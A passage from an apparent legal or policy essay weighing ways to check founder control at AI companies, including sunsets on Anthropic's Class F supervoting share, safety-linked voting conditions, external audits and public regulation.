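Bebchuk and Kastiel favour a time-based sunset, under which unequal votes would end after ten or 15 years unless a majority of stockholders unconnected to the founder agreed to extend them. A ten-year limit would make the Class F share expire in November 2036. If the founders are right that the most dangerous period of AI development is close, they would keep their votes for most or all of it. A sunset would mainly matter if they were wrong about the timing, or if they tried to keep control after the danger had passed.

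The Class F share's sunset depends instead on how many founders remain. The draft that Reuters saw reportedly counted co-founders "or their successors", while Lichtenberg's account of the published prospectus mentions only the seven founders. If successors did count, the share could outlast all seven founders, and Anthropic would face the problem with heirs that Bebchuk and Kastiel describe at Viacom.

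A time limit also lets investors decide whether to extend the founders' votes, though Anthropic could avoid this by having the trust approve an extension instead. Nor would a time limit end a famous founder's influence. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that star chief executives have significant power over their boards that does not come from any formal role in choosing directors. OpenAI's directors encountered this power when they dismissed Sam Altman, who had no supervoting shares.

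A sunset based on ownership would follow Goshen and Hamdani's principle that control should go with a large investment. Anthropic already has a weak version, which requires founders to keep 2% of the stock they held at the listing. Raising the minimum to half would make founders bear more of the cost of their decisions, but it would also force them to choose between keeping their votes and honoring their pledge to charity. They would also lose more money from a costly safety delay, so a remedy designed for investors can make an AI company less cautious.

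Tying votes to safety duties targets the problem more directly. For example, the Class F share could lose its votes if Anthropic released a major model without an independent review. If those votes passed to public stockholders, an investor who wanted control might welcome a safety failure, so the trust would be a safer recipient. A milder version would require the founders to weigh the public benefit whenever they vote the share, and let the trust enforce that duty. Either version needs clear definitions of "major model" and "adequate review", or the founders and the trust will end up in court over them.

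Outside audits would give directors and trustees a source of facts besides the company's own staff. Anthropic's trustees can already request an external review of a Risk Report, though it may arrive after the model is on sale. The review would be more useful if it were required before release. But auditors who hope to be hired again may soften their findings. And an audit restrains founders only if someone who reads it has the power to act, and at SpaceX that person would probably be Musk.

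Only public regulation could bind founders who have not agreed to it, because Musk and Zuckerberg can defeat any stockholder proposal at their own companies but cannot vote down a law. A rule that applies to every developer also weakens the argument that a careful company must hurry because a careless one will not wait. A regulator can also act for the hospital and its patients, who have no part in the decision under company law.

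Regulation also has limits. Officials may understand new models less well than the developers do, and they cannot easily regulate companies abroad. Governments also want powerful AI for themselves, as Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War showed. When a government asks for fewer safeguards, the company's leaders have to be willing to refuse.
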